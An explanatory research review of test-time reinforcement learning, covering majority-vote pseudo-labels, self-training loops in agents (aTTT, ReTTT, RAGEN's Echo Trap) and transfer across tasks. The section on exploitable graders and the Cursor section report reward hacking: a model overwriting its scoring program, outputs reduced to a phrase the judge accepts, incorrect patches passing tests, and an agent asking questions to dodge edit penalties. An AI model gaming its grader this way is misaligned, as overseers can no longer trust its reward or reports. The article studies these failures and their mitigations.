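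Rewarding the most common answer can work well when that answer is usually right. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method raised the score of a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, from 32.7% to 73.0% on MATH-500 and from 7.7% to 15.8% on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 harder problems.

When the most common answer is wrong, the same procedure strengthens the mistake. *TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 32 solutions in which 18 share a wrong answer, 10 are correct and 4 have other wrong answers. GRPO then gives each of the 18 an advantage of 0.88 and each of the others, including the 10 correct solutions, an advantage of −1.13.

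He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out how far one round can go. If p is the leading answer's share and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current policy, the best possible update gives a new share of

p′ = p e<sup>1/β</sup> / (p e<sup>1/β</sup> + 1 − p).

This multiplies the odds of the leading answer by e<sup>1/β</sup>. A real training step goes only part of the way. Suppose that each round doubles the odds, and that the other answers shrink in proportion:

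| Rounds of training | Leading wrong answer | Correct answer | Correct solutions expected among 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 31% | 10.0 |
| 1 | 72% | 20% | 6.4 |
| 2 | 84% | 12% | 3.7 |
| 3 | 91% | 6% | 2.0 |
| 4 | 95% | 3% | 1.1 |
| 5 | 98% | 2% | 0.5 |

After five rounds, a new sample of 32 has a 58% chance of containing no correct solution. He et al. prove that the leading answer's share approaches 100% if the same answer always wins the vote and every update raises its share. The result therefore depends on which answer led at the start.

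*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two ways in which a vote can be wrong. The model's most probable answer may be wrong, or a small sample may happen to favour a different answer. Larger samples reduce only the second kind of error. For a question with two possible answers, of which the model gives the correct one with probability q, the chance that m votes miss the model's most probable answer is at most exp(−2m(q − ½)²), which shrinks quickly as m grows.

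If q is 60%, the vote picks the correct answer 68% of the time with 5 solutions, 85% with 25 and 98% with 101. If q is 40%, the figures are 32%, 15% and 2%. More samples make the label more stable, whether it is right or wrong.

A common measure of reward quality, the share of rewards that are correct, can hide the problem. In one case that Gupta and Joshi cite, only 37% of the majority labels were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were, because a wrong answer that differs from a wrong label still gets the correct reward of 0. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern on MATH-500, where about 94% of rewards were correct both early and late in training. By the end, 82% of the remaining errors were rewards for wrong answers, which teach the model to repeat those answers.

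### Agreement rises while accuracy falls

He and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on a large set of mathematics problems, once with majority-vote labels and once with the true answers. At first, the two runs did about equally well on new problems. Later, accuracy fell in the majority-vote run even as its reward kept rising. The team tried five rewards that models can compute from their own outputs, and tuned settings such as the number of solutions and the strength of the penalty. Performance eventually declined with nearly every combination, and even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

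Small sets of questions were an exception. Training on them avoided collapse in these experiments even when the model's initial answers were all wrong, and He and colleagues conclude that test-time training is a safe use of the method. Wang and colleagues report a counterexample in November 2026. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, with 32 solutions per problem. The majority label was almost always wrong, agreement among the solutions approached 100%, and validation accuracy fell from 0.8% to zero. The loss was small, but all four methods they tried with this model and problem set collapsed, including their own, so using a small set of questions does not prevent collapse when the model starts with almost no correct answers.

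Average accuracy can also rise while the model gets worse at particular questions. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) followed individual problems across three models in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. They classed 21.6% of problems as ones the models got worse at and only 0.7% as newly learned. Most of the gain came from problems the models could already solve and now solved more consistently.

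Lin and colleagues also looked at the MATH-500 problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct ended up getting wrong. The correct answer won the vote on these problems about 58% of the time at the start of training, but almost never in the last third. They call the early period, when correct answers can still win, the "Correct-Answer Extinction Window". The flip rate is the share of problems whose leading answer changes from one step to the next. It rises while answers compete and drops before accuracy does, so it can serve as a warning sign that requires no labels.

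The size of the damage is less certain than its direction. Lin and colleagues report that this Llama model's accuracy fell on 54% of MATH-500 problems, by an average of 63 percentage points. The only group that improved was the 0.2% of problems it newly learned. These figures imply that overall accuracy fell by about 34 points, but the paper's main results show it rising from 43.9% to 52.1%. The two sets of figures may come from different samples or starting points.

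### Remedies for different faults

If the model's most common answer is wrong, correcting it reliably requires evidence from outside the model. Liao and colleagues have a second model turn each solution into a short Python program, run it, and compare the result with the solution's answer. Each solution that passes counts as several votes, five in the best setting. In the 18-to-10 example, suppose 6 of the 10 correct solutions and 3 of the 18 with the leading wrong answer pass. At five votes per passing solution, the correct answer gets 34 votes and the wrong one 30.

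This beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, and raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 15.8% to 20.8% on AIME 2024. The checker was about 73% accurate, and giving extra votes to the solutions that passed was more reliable than counting only those solutions. On logic puzzles, where a solver checked the answers, the untrained model scored 52.1%. Majority-vote training lowered this to 48.6%, while training with the solver's checks raised it to 78.5%.

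Shen and colleagues get their outside evidence from a separate set of questions with known answers, which they use to train a small model to judge solutions. The training focuses mainly on cases where the majority is wrong or a minority is right. During test-time training, this judge checks the leading answer. If it rejects that answer, it checks the runner-up, and if it accepts neither, every solution gets a reward of 0 and the question produces no update. On the same 92,160 solutions, the judge reduced the number of wrong rewards from 5,100 to 3,365. It removed 73% of the rewards for wrong answers but also withheld more rewards from correct ones. Accuracy rose in all nine configurations, for example from 56.1% to 59.4% for one small model on a set of competition problems.

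Another fault is that GRPO gives large advantages to rare successes. These may deserve a large update when the grader is trustworthy. But when a majority vote supplies the labels, successes are rare only if even the leading answer has little support, so the largest advantages go to the least reliable labels. Yu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, also found that very common answers were mostly right and very rare ones mostly wrong, while answers of intermediate frequency were hard to classify as either. Their method, DDRL, trains on solutions with the leading answer and on the rarest alternatives, leaves out most of those in between, and fixes the advantages at +1 and −1. It then fine-tunes the model on solutions that agree with a new majority vote.

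DDRL raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on three benchmarks from 45.9% to 52.9%. Most of the gain came from the final fine-tuning, since leaving out middling answers and fixing the advantages raised the score only to 47.0%. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, those two changes produced almost all of the gain, from 35.3% to 39.7%. Neither would correct the 18-to-10 example, because the wrong answer would still be the label.

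Drawing more samples addresses chance errors in the vote. When Wang and colleagues compared 16, 32 and 64 solutions per question, larger samples gave steadier labels and improvement. Their method makes smaller updates when the vote is weak. It trains on pairs of solutions, one that agrees with the majority and one that doesn't, and increases the model's preference for the first. Each pair is weighted in proportion to v<sup>1/b</sup>, where v measures how strongly the model already prefers the first solution and b is twice the leading answer's share of the vote.

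Suppose one question has two such pairs, with v at 0.8 and 0.4. If 90% of solutions agree, the pairs get about 60% and 40% of the weight. If only 25% agree, they get 80% and 20%. Training then concentrates on the first pair, which the model already ranks as the vote does, and the upper limit on the size of the update falls by more than a fifth. The method is no more cautious when a large majority agrees on a wrong answer than when it agrees on a right one. It matched or beat the best alternative in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark, including two where every method collapsed.

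Lin and colleagues try to preserve correct minority answers during the early window. While the leading answer keeps changing, their method, TTRL-Guard, reduces the reward and gives a small positive reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes. The ten correct solutions in the 18-to-10 example would qualify. Once the model settles on one answer to a contested question, the method skips some of the updates for that question. TTRL-Guard reduced the share of damaged problems for the Llama model from 60.2% to 28.0% and raised its average accuracy on four benchmarks from 24.1% to 29.2%. The method works best when the model initially gets 30% to 70% of answers right, and its settings may need retuning for each dataset.

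### From mathematics questions to agents

Nearly all of this evidence comes from short mathematics questions and small models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and some of these models may already have been trained on the test problems. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time. Training it with random rewards raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. A gain on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a reward is good.

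Unlike the score-then-update protocol, these studies also usually score the model on the same questions it trained on. Liao and colleagues, however, tested transfer to a different competition. Majority-vote training on AIME 2024 raised accuracy there from 28.6% to 42.9%, and adding the Python checks raised it to 45.4%. The gains were therefore not just memorised answers, at least when the model moved from one set of mathematics problems to another.

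Majority voting is hard to use with agents. It requires final answers that a program can compare, but two correct patches for a bug may share hardly any text. It also requires many attempts at each task, and an agent often gets only one. Tool use may also make the vote less reliable. When Liao and colleagues let a model call tools while solving mathematics problems, majority-vote training lowered its accuracy. They attribute this to the votes mixing reasoning mistakes with tool-use mistakes.

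The same feedback loop should occur in agents that judge their own work. If an agent misunderstands a bug report and then writes tests based on the same misunderstanding, a wrong patch will pass. Training on that result makes the misunderstanding more likely next time. Tests written by someone else break this loop, but the agent may still learn to exploit their weaknesses.

### Automatic graders that a model can exploit

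A grader's weakness does the most harm if the model can trigger it reliably. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the grader for simple arithmetic tasks wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and accuracy after training was 0.6% instead of 85.6%. When another trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it. By the end of one training run with a language model as the judge, 94% of outputs were just the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge tended to accept.

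A flawed reward doesn't always lead to collapse. In another study, incomplete unit tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points and accuracy on new problems by only 0.20. However, the model didn't produce more wrong programs that passed the tests as training went on. Incomplete tests are common in agent tasks too. For 28.5% of sampled tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, an automated attacker found an incorrect patch that passed the tests.

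Agents may also be able to change the grader, because they can edit files and run commands. In one experiment, a small model that could overwrite the program that scored it did so in 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of the coding problems. Penalising attempts in which the model's internal activations resembled those for taking shortcuts reduced the overwriting to 24.9% and raised the solve rate to 12.0%. Restricting access may be simpler. When researchers hardened the graders for a set of tool-use tasks, the rate of exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8% and the agents' success didn't change. Gupta and Joshi found no studies of how grader errors affect training on agent tasks, so the evidence for those tasks comes from audits of existing graders.

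### Rewards from live users

Cursor has described two systems that learn from what users do. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, cover Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

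0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model should make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next update takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with an acceptance rate 28% higher. If that is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had far fewer bad ones to reject.

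Jackson and colleagues release a new version of Composer, Cursor's coding agent, as often as every five hours. In a comparison on live traffic, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These gains are modest given that each update uses billions of tokens.

Besides making the broken tool calls described earlier, Composer learned to exploit its reward by asking the user questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty by asking a question instead of making a risky edit. Asking is sensible when a request is unclear, but asking never received a lower reward than editing, and the share of responses with edits began to fall sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

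Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such exploits easier to catch, because a user who needs working code will notice when the agent stops writing it. Users are less likely to notice a subtle bug, and if they keep an edit that contains one, the system rewards the bug along with the rest of the edit. As agents take on longer tasks, Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. Each judgement will then cover many more of the agent's actions.

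## When the agent trains on its own repeated behaviour

Some methods for updating weights during deployment need no reward. They train the model to predict the text of its own attempt, which is available even halfway through a task. This avoids grading errors, but the model then generates its next steps using weights trained on its previous ones. Each update adds new information while the agent is making progress, but once the agent gets stuck repeating a mistake, it trains on more and more copies of that mistake.

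*No Time Like the Present*, Wang and colleagues' work on training within an attempt, describes a typical case in which an agent had to put two bars of soap in a garbage can. The agent picked up one bar and tried to take the second while still holding the first, which had no effect. It then put the first bar back on the counter, picked up the second, put that back too, and continued like this until it reached the 50-step limit, without ever going to the garbage can. The agent's weights were frozen, so training didn't cause the loop, but training on these steps would have strengthened it.

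### The same reward for every action

A model learns to predict a text by making each part of it more probable. For an attempt with actions a<sub>t</sub> in contexts c<sub>t</sub>, the quantity to minimise is

L(θ) = −Σ<sub>t</sub> log π<sub>θ</sub>(a<sub>t</sub> | c<sub>t</sub>),

and a training step with step size η is

θ ← θ + η Σ<sub>t</sub> ∇log π<sub>θ</sub>(a<sub>t</sub> | c<sub>t</sub>).

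An agent that trains on everything it writes takes a policy-gradient step with an advantage of 1 for every action. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, describe reinforcement learning for language models in general as supervised training on the model's own outputs, with each output weighted according to the rewards. If successes have a weight of 1 and failures 0, the model imitates only its successes. *Limite 1B* (2026) shows this for the basic policy gradient without a baseline. An agent that trains on everything also gives its failures a weight of 1, so it imitates them too.

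Suppose the agent holding the soap has a 60% chance of putting it back, a 30% chance of carrying it to the garbage can and a 10% chance of doing something else. It puts the soap back. With a separate parameter for each option and a step size of 1, training on that action changes the probabilities as follows:

| Next action | Before | After training on it once | After training on it three times | After one penalty instead |
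|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the soap back | 60% | 74% | 85% | 44% |
| Carry it to the garbage can | 30% | 18% | 10% | 44% |
| Something else | 10% | 7% | 5% | 12% |

The last column uses an advantage of −1. One such penalty makes the right action as likely as the wrong one, but training on the agent's own text never applies a penalty.

An agent that imitates only its correct work can still lose variety if its errors aren't penalised. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained one mathematics model only on its correct answers and another only on its wrong ones, by making those less likely. The first model solved more problems than the untrained model when given one try at each, but fewer when given more than eight, because its answers had become too similar. The second model was about as accurate on a single try as one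 trained with GRPO, and it kept most of the variety in its answers.

When all actions get the same reward, the expected update is zero, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average gradient. Self-training therefore doesn't favour good or bad actions on average. But each step makes the action the agent just took more likely, so the agent tends to repeat it and train on it again. Chung, Thomas and colleagues call this "committal" behaviour in *Beyond variance reduction* (2020). They tested a choice between an action that always paid 1 and one that always paid 0, with a baseline of −1, so that even the worse action had a positive advantage. With natural policy gradients, between 5% and 22% of runs settled on the worse action, depending on the step size. This happened even though the rewards were deterministic and the better action had twice the advantage of the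 worse one, whereas in self-training the advantages are equal.

Chance alone can then remove options. Suppose a model writes ten samples, a new model copies their frequencies exactly, and the process repeats. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) shows that each round removes a tenth of the diversity on average, and that eventually only one option remains, selected by chance. If two options start out equally common, the probability that two samples differ falls on average from 50% to about 6% after 20 rounds. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) compares this to genetic drift, in which one variant of a gene replaces the others in a small population without being any better.

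Real language models also drift when they train on their own output. *Break Step* (2026) repeated this training for three generations with eight models. In five of them, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by roughly 33% to 100%. By the third generation, one model was producing loops of brackets and punctuation.

### Agentic Test-Time Training

In July 2026, Wang and colleagues proposed Agentic Test-Time Training (aTTT), a way to weaken the loop without using a reward. aTTT trains a LoRA adapter for two gradient steps after every five steps of an attempt. The system resets the adapter when the attempt ends. The training text is either the agent's latest reasoning and action, the latest observation from the environment, or a short progress summary that the original model writes.

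The formula above holds only approximately for the agent's own text, because the method trains on the latest message without the preceding history. The update therefore makes that text more likely in general, not only in the situation where the agent wrote it.

To measure repetition, Wang and colleagues compare the set of words W(x) in the new training text with the sets from all earlier updates in the attempt, and take the largest overlap:

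ρ(x) = max<sub>x′</sub> |W(x) ∩ W(x′)| / |W(x) ∪ W(x′)|.

For example, "put soapbar 1 on countertop 1" and "put soapbar 4 on countertop 1" share five of their six distinct words, an overlap of 0.83. "Go to garbagecan 1" and the first command share one of their eight distinct words, an overlap of 0.13. In failed attempts, the overlap rose early and stayed high, while in successful attempts the agent kept producing new text.

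One simple remedy is to skip any update with an overlap above 0.5. But this also discards new details in a mostly repeated text, such as the name of an object the agent has just found. aTTT instead keeps every update and gives each token its own weight. If f is the number of times a three-token sequence containing that token has appeared in earlier training text, counting the most frequent such sequence, the weight is

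w = max(w<sub>min</sub>, 1/(1 + f)), with w<sub>min</sub> = 0.05.

Suppose "put soapbar 1 on countertop 1" has appeared four times and the agent now writes "put soapbar 1 on garbagecan 1". If each word is one token, "put soapbar 1" and "soapbar 1 on" have both appeared four times, so the first four words each have a weight of 1/5. No earlier text contains "1 on garbagecan" or "on garbagecan 1", so the last two words, which name the new destination, each have a weight of 1, five times that of each repeated word.

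An attempt of 50 steps allows at most ten updates. If the same phrase appears once in each, its weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/10, which add up to 2.9 instead of 10. The weights stay positive, so aTTT still reinforces a stuck agent's behaviour, though more slowly than ordinary training does.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on ALFWorld, a set of 140 household tasks in text form. Without training, Qwen3.5-9B completed 50.7% of them. Training once before the attempt raised this to 52.4%, and training during the attempt gave these results:

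| Training during the attempt | Own text | Observations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 53.1% | 51.0% | 52.1% |
| Skipping repeated updates | 53.8% | 52.1% | 54.0% |
| Reweighting tokens (aTTT) | 55.7% | 55.5% | 54.3% |

The gap between 53.1% and 55.7% is only slightly larger than its standard error, but reweighting beat unfiltered training in all nine combinations of three models and three kinds of text. Unfiltered training scored below the untrained agent in only two of the nine, both times by less than a point, so it did less damage than the theory might suggest. The size of the gain over no training is somewhat uncertain, because an appendix gives the untrained score as 51.4%.

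The best text to train on depended on the model. Qwen3.5-4B did best when trained on observations. It completed only 1.9% of tasks without training, repeated its previous action 71% of the time, and wrote commands the environment could not parse 30% of the time, so little of its own text was worth imitating. Gemma-3-12B, which explored slowly but rarely repeated its last action, did best when trained on summaries.

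On 150 software issues from SWE-bench Lite, training on reweighted summaries raised the share solved from 35.6% to 38.4% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 57.8% to 62.7% for Qwen3.5-27B. With the same adapter size, the larger model gained nothing on ALFWorld, but its training text for the software issues was about six times as repetitive. Wang and colleagues didn't include unfiltered training in this comparison, so the gain could come from training on summaries rather than from reweighting them.

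### Testing whether repetition is the problem

With unfiltered training, the agent moved much further from the original model in failed attempts. The KL divergence rose above 2.0 in later updates, while with reweighting it stayed below 0.5. Skipping repeated updates kept it even lower but usually gave lower success rates than reweighting, so staying close to the original model isn't enough to explain the gains.

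Any method that trains less would reduce drift, so Wang and colleagues also skipped updates at random, at the same rate as the repetition filter. Random skipping didn't match the filter's results. The filter mostly removes late updates. When Qwen3.5-4B trained on its own text, the filter skipped 97% of updates late in an attempt and 16% of early ones. The control therefore supports the idea that repeated text is worse training material, but it tests only the version that skips whole updates. A matching test of aTTT would reduce the weights of randomly chosen tokens by the same total amount as aTTT does.

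Training more often didn't help either. Updating after every step gave a success rate of 51.0%, compared with 55.7% when updating every five steps and 54.5% when updating every ten. Texts from consecutive steps also overlapped more.

Reweighting can't explain why the agent with aTTT succeeded in the soap example, so the example is weaker evidence for reweighting than it looks. The agent took the same first eight steps as the frozen one, then carried the first bar to the garbage can and finished the task in 14 steps. When the two diverged, it had trained only once, after step 5 and before the loop began. At that first update there was no earlier training text, so every token had a weight of 1, as in unfiltered training.

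In another control, Wang and colleagues compared training with memory by putting the same kind of summary in the prompt instead of training on it. Qwen3.5-9B completed 49.3% of the tasks this way, compared with 54.3% when it trained on the summaries. They suggest that the summary competes for the model's attention with a growing record of recent steps, and report that the agent returned to its old patterns in attempts longer than 30 steps. Penalizing repeated words during generation didn't work either, and the agent scored 49.7%. The prompt test covered only one way of writing and placing a summary, and later work got better results from text in the prompt.

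### Training on revised lessons

aTTT gives new tokens full weight even when they are part of a mistake, as when the agent puts the soap in a different wrong place each time. In *ReTTT*, published in October 2026, Li, Zhang and colleagues reran aTTT with Qwen3.5-9B on ALFWorld and grouped the tasks by the length of a reference solution. aTTT's advantage over the untrained agent was 16.7 points on short tasks, 6.4 on medium ones and zero on long ones. This is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' view that the method helps most when a capable agent drifts over a long attempt. However, the short group has only 18 tasks, so its gain amounts to three tasks.

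ReTTT trains on lessons instead of raw text. Every five steps, the agent reads the history and writes up to three lessons, each a question and answer about what it has achieved, what failed, what remains to be done or how to recover. Each lesson must cite steps that support it, and fixed rules reject the lesson if those steps don't exist or contradict it. The agent can record progress only if the environment's response confirms that its action worked.

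The system compares each accepted lesson with stored lessons of the same type, using the same overlap measure as aTTT. It adds the new lesson if the overlap is below 0.3, merges it with the stored one if the overlap is between 0.3 and 0.7, and replaces the stored one if the overlap is 0.7 or higher. It then trains an adapter on the new and changed lessons, plus up to two old ones. The lessons don't appear in the prompt when the agent acts, so they can affect its actions only through the weights. The adapter lasts for one attempt, as in aTTT.

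A lesson drawn from a failure can give the agent something worth imitating. In one task, the agent had to cool an object but had only put it in the refrigerator. ALFWorld also requires a separate cooling action. Training on what the agent did would have made the mistake more likely. ReTTT instead trained on a lesson that the cooling action was still needed. Such lessons partly make up for the missing penalties.

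The question-and-answer version of ReTTT completed 63.6% of the ALFWorld tasks, compared with 51.4% for aTTT and 47.1% without training. On the longest tasks, it completed 53.3%, compared with 38.7% for aTTT. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated experiments, it scored 26.7% and aTTT scored 15.0%. Of 60 software issues, it solved 26 (43.3%) and aTTT solved 24 (40.0%). With Gemma 4 12B, ReTTT again beat aTTT on all three benchmarks.

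Li and colleagues then removed parts of the method on ALFWorld:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full method | 63.6% |
| Without retraining on old lessons | 62.1% |
| Without checking lessons against the record | 59.3% |
| Without merging or replacing lessons | 57.9% |
| Original model writes the lessons | 56.4% |
| Lessons in the prompt, weights frozen | 53.6% |
| No lessons and no training | 47.1% |

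Checking and revising the lessons helped more than retraining on old ones. Out of 140 tasks, retraining added two successes, checking added six, and revising added eight.

The main comparison combines two effects that can also be separated using the table. Li and colleagues conclude that lessons work ten points better in the weights than in the prompt, but the original model writes the lessons in the prompt version, while the adapted model writes them in the full method. When the original model writes them in both cases, training beats the prompt by only 2.9 points, or four tasks. The other 7.1 points come from also training the model that writes the lessons on them.

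That is also a self-training loop, because earlier lessons influence how the agent interprets later evidence. In one example, the adapted model drew specific search advice from failed searches, while the original model repeated general advice and ran out of steps. The loop could also reinforce a false lesson. If the agent writes nearly the same lesson again, the new version replaces the old one, counts as changed, and goes back into training at full weight. The checks reduce this danger by rejecting claims that the record contradicts, but they rely on fixed rules and text matching, so a false lesson can get through if nothing in the record contradicts it. Stored rules can regenerate errors in a similar way even when the weights are frozen.

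ReTTT took about 8% more total computing time than aTTT. It made about half as many gradient steps, but the agent read an average of 28,000 tokens per attempt to write its lessons.

### The Echo Trap in training before release

Repetition can also come to dominate an agent's behaviour when a reward is available. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained small models on games and a simulated web shop with ordinary reinforcement learning. The training took place before deployment and ran for up to 200 rounds of 128 attempts each, but the models still learned from their own trajectories.

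In one game, the agent chose between two options called Phoenix and Dragon. Phoenix always paid 0.15, and Dragon paid 1 a quarter of the time, so Dragon was better on average. Early in training, the agent gave varied reasons for its choices. By step 150, its answers were nearly identical and said only that it was choosing Dragon, without explaining why. RAGEN calls this the "Echo Trap", in which the agent keeps reusing reasoning that earned a reward and stops exploring. The reward didn't discourage the empty reasoning because Dragon was the correct choice. Performance later collapsed in this game and in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets.

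Some signs appeared before the collapse. The most useful was the spread of rewards among attempts at the same task, which shrinks as the agent's behaviour becomes uniform:

| Task | Spread of rewards drops | Average reward | Gradient spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix and Dragon | about step 70 | peaks at step 120 | step 170 |
| FrozenLake (crossing slippery ice) | step 40 | collapses at step 90 | step 90 |
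| Sokoban | about step 10 | collapses at about the same time | step 110 |

The spread gave 50 steps of warning in FrozenLake but none in Sokoban. Runs were unlikely to recover once the gradient spiked. Entropy, a measure of how varied the model's output is, fell steadily in healthy runs but tended to change suddenly in failing ones.

The main remedy is to train only on the tasks where the agent's rewards vary most. In FrozenLake, using the top 75% of tasks delayed collapse from step 100 to step 140, and using the top half avoided it for the whole run. These results are for PPO with a second network that predicts rewards; the gains were smaller with GRPO. The full method, StarPO-S, keeps only the top quarter of tasks. It also removes the penalty for moving away from the original model and lets the probability of rewarded actions rise by 28%, rather than 20%, before clipping.

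*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, explains why uniform rewards are harmful. When rewards are uniform, the update comes almost entirely from the penalties that control distance and entropy, as in GRPO groups without a signal. These penalties push the model in the same way on every task, so its reasoning becomes a template that fits any task. In Sokoban, training only on the quarter of tasks with the most varied rewards gave a success rate of 21.1%, compared with 11.0% for the quarter with the least varied.

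Entropy can miss this kind of collapse, because a model can word the same template in many ways. RAGEN-2 therefore tested whether a piece of reasoning could be matched to the task it came from. Across training runs, one such measure had a correlation of 0.39 with final success, while the correlations for entropy were slightly negative.

Varied rewards aren't always informative, since luck also makes them vary. RAGEN-2 tested filtering by reward spread in increasingly random versions of FrozenLake, and found that it helped up to 50% randomness but no longer did at 80%.

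A deployed agent would also need several attempts at each task to calculate the spread. The overlap measure in aTTT needs only one attempt and no reward, so it is easier to use during deployment. However, it can't distinguish a harmful loop from a routine the task requires, such as running the same tests after every edit. Both aTTT and ReTTT discard the adapter after each attempt, so a bad habit in the weights can't affect the next task.

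## How an update for one task affects others

An agent that discards its adapter after each attempt loses anything in it that might have helped on the next task. An agent that keeps its weight changes can build on earlier work, but it uses the same weights in xarray, a database and an email program. An update from one of them therefore changes its behaviour in the others, which can help or harm its performance there.

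### One set of weights for every task

In the example with actions A and B, each decision had its own parameter. Now suppose the agent describes each situation by a list of numbers x, and shared weights θ give the logit difference between two actions as θ · x. An update in situation x changes θ in proportion to x. It therefore changes the logit difference in another situation x′ in proportion to x · x′, which measures how much the two descriptions overlap.

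Suppose an agent chooses between searching a whole directory and opening one likely file, with a 50% chance of each. It searches the directory in xarray and succeeds, and an update with step size 4 raises the probability of searching there to 73%. The update also changes the probability of searching in a second repository, where the agent has never worked. On a scale where a situation's overlap with itself is 1, an overlap of 0.5 between the two repositories raises that probability to 62%, and an overlap of −0.5 lowers it to 38%. If the success in xarray was luck, the agent now has an unjustified habit in both repositories.

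Language models behave in the same way when the step is small. Training on action a in context c changes the probability of any other action a′ in any other context c′ by

Δ log π<sub>θ</sub>(a′ | c′) ≈ η A ∇log π<sub>θ</sub>(a | c) · ∇log π<sub>θ</sub>(a′ | c′).

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, work out the harm to tasks that an agent has already mastered. Suppose its weights are at a minimum of the loss on the old tasks, and it takes a step of size η along the gradient g of a new task. The old loss then rises by about

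(η²/2) g<sup>T</sup>Hg,

where the matrix H measures how sharply the old loss curves upwards in each direction. A step in a direction that the old tasks don't depend on costs almost nothing, while a step of the same size in a sensitive direction can do a lot of damage. If the agent has not yet mastered the old tasks, it isn't at a minimum, and the update may improve them.

Noise adds to this harm even when it cancels out for the new task, because the formula squares the gradient and errors in opposite directions don't offset each other. In the choice between A and B, every single-attempt gradient was five times the expected size. If an old task is sensitive to the same parameter, an update from one attempt does 25 times as much harm as a step along the expected gradient. Averaging the gradients from 16 attempts before updating reduces this to 2.5 times.

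### Backward and forward transfer

To measure such effects, researchers test the agent on every task after every stage of learning. Let R<sub>i,j</sub> be the score on task j after stage i, and R<sub>0,j</sub> the score before any learning. For K tasks, backward and forward transfer are

BWT = (1/(K − 1)) Σ<sub>k=1…K−1</sub> (R<sub>K,k</sub> − R<sub>k,k</sub>),

FWT = (1/(K − 1)) Σ<sub>k=2…K</sub> (R<sub>k−1,k</sub> − R<sub>0,k</sub>).

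Backward transfer compares the final score on each earlier task with the score just after learning it, so a negative value means forgetting. Forward transfer compares the score on each task just before learning it with the untrained score. Here is an invented example:

| Tested | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any learning | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| After learning task 1 | 60% | 36% | 48% |
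| After learning task 2 | 55% | 50% | 54% |
| After learning task 3 | 50% | 48% | 70% |

The agent's score falls from 60% to 50% on task 1 and from 50% to 48% on task 2, an average backward transfer of −6 points. Its scores on tasks 2 and 3 rise by 6 and 4 points before it learns them, an average forward transfer of +5 points. The agent forgets part of what it learned but still ends above its starting score on all three tasks.

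The gain ΔS in the score-then-update protocol is another form of forward transfer. In this example it is (0 + 6 + 4)/3, or 3.3 points, where the 0 is for the first task, which has no earlier tasks to learn from. ΔS leaves out backward transfer, which makes sense if old tasks never return, but not if the agent will go back to an old repository.

### Eight methods in a staged test

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways of updating Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Each method goes through a series of stages, with about 500 training examples per stage, and starts each new stage from whatever it has kept from earlier ones.

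| Method | What it changes | How it learns |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | Prompt | Reflects on results, rewrites the prompt and keeps the best versions |
| ACE | Playbook in the prompt | Adds, keeps or drops individual lessons |
| SFT | All weights | Imitates correct answers |
| SDFT | All weights | Also learns from the previous stage's model as a teacher |
| GRPO | All weights | Compares the rewards of eight answers to each question |
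| SDPO | All weights | Learns to prefer its higher-scoring answers |
| Cartridges | Small trained prefix | Trains a new prefix at each stage, with the model frozen |
| In-place TTT | Selected layers | Adjusts to each input, then resets |

One test moves from tool use to financial questions and then to biology. GEPA raised the finance score by almost 40% during the finance stage, but after the biology stage the score was nearly back at its untrained level. ACE showed a milder version of the same pattern. Only SDFT finished the test at or above the untrained scores on all three tasks, while SDPO did so on finance and biology.

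GEPA's prompt may have lost the finance answer format rather than a skill. The finance task requires answers in a box, the biology task requires them inside a tag, and an answer in the wrong format scores zero. An agent whose prompt describes only the biology format could therefore fail nearly every finance question.

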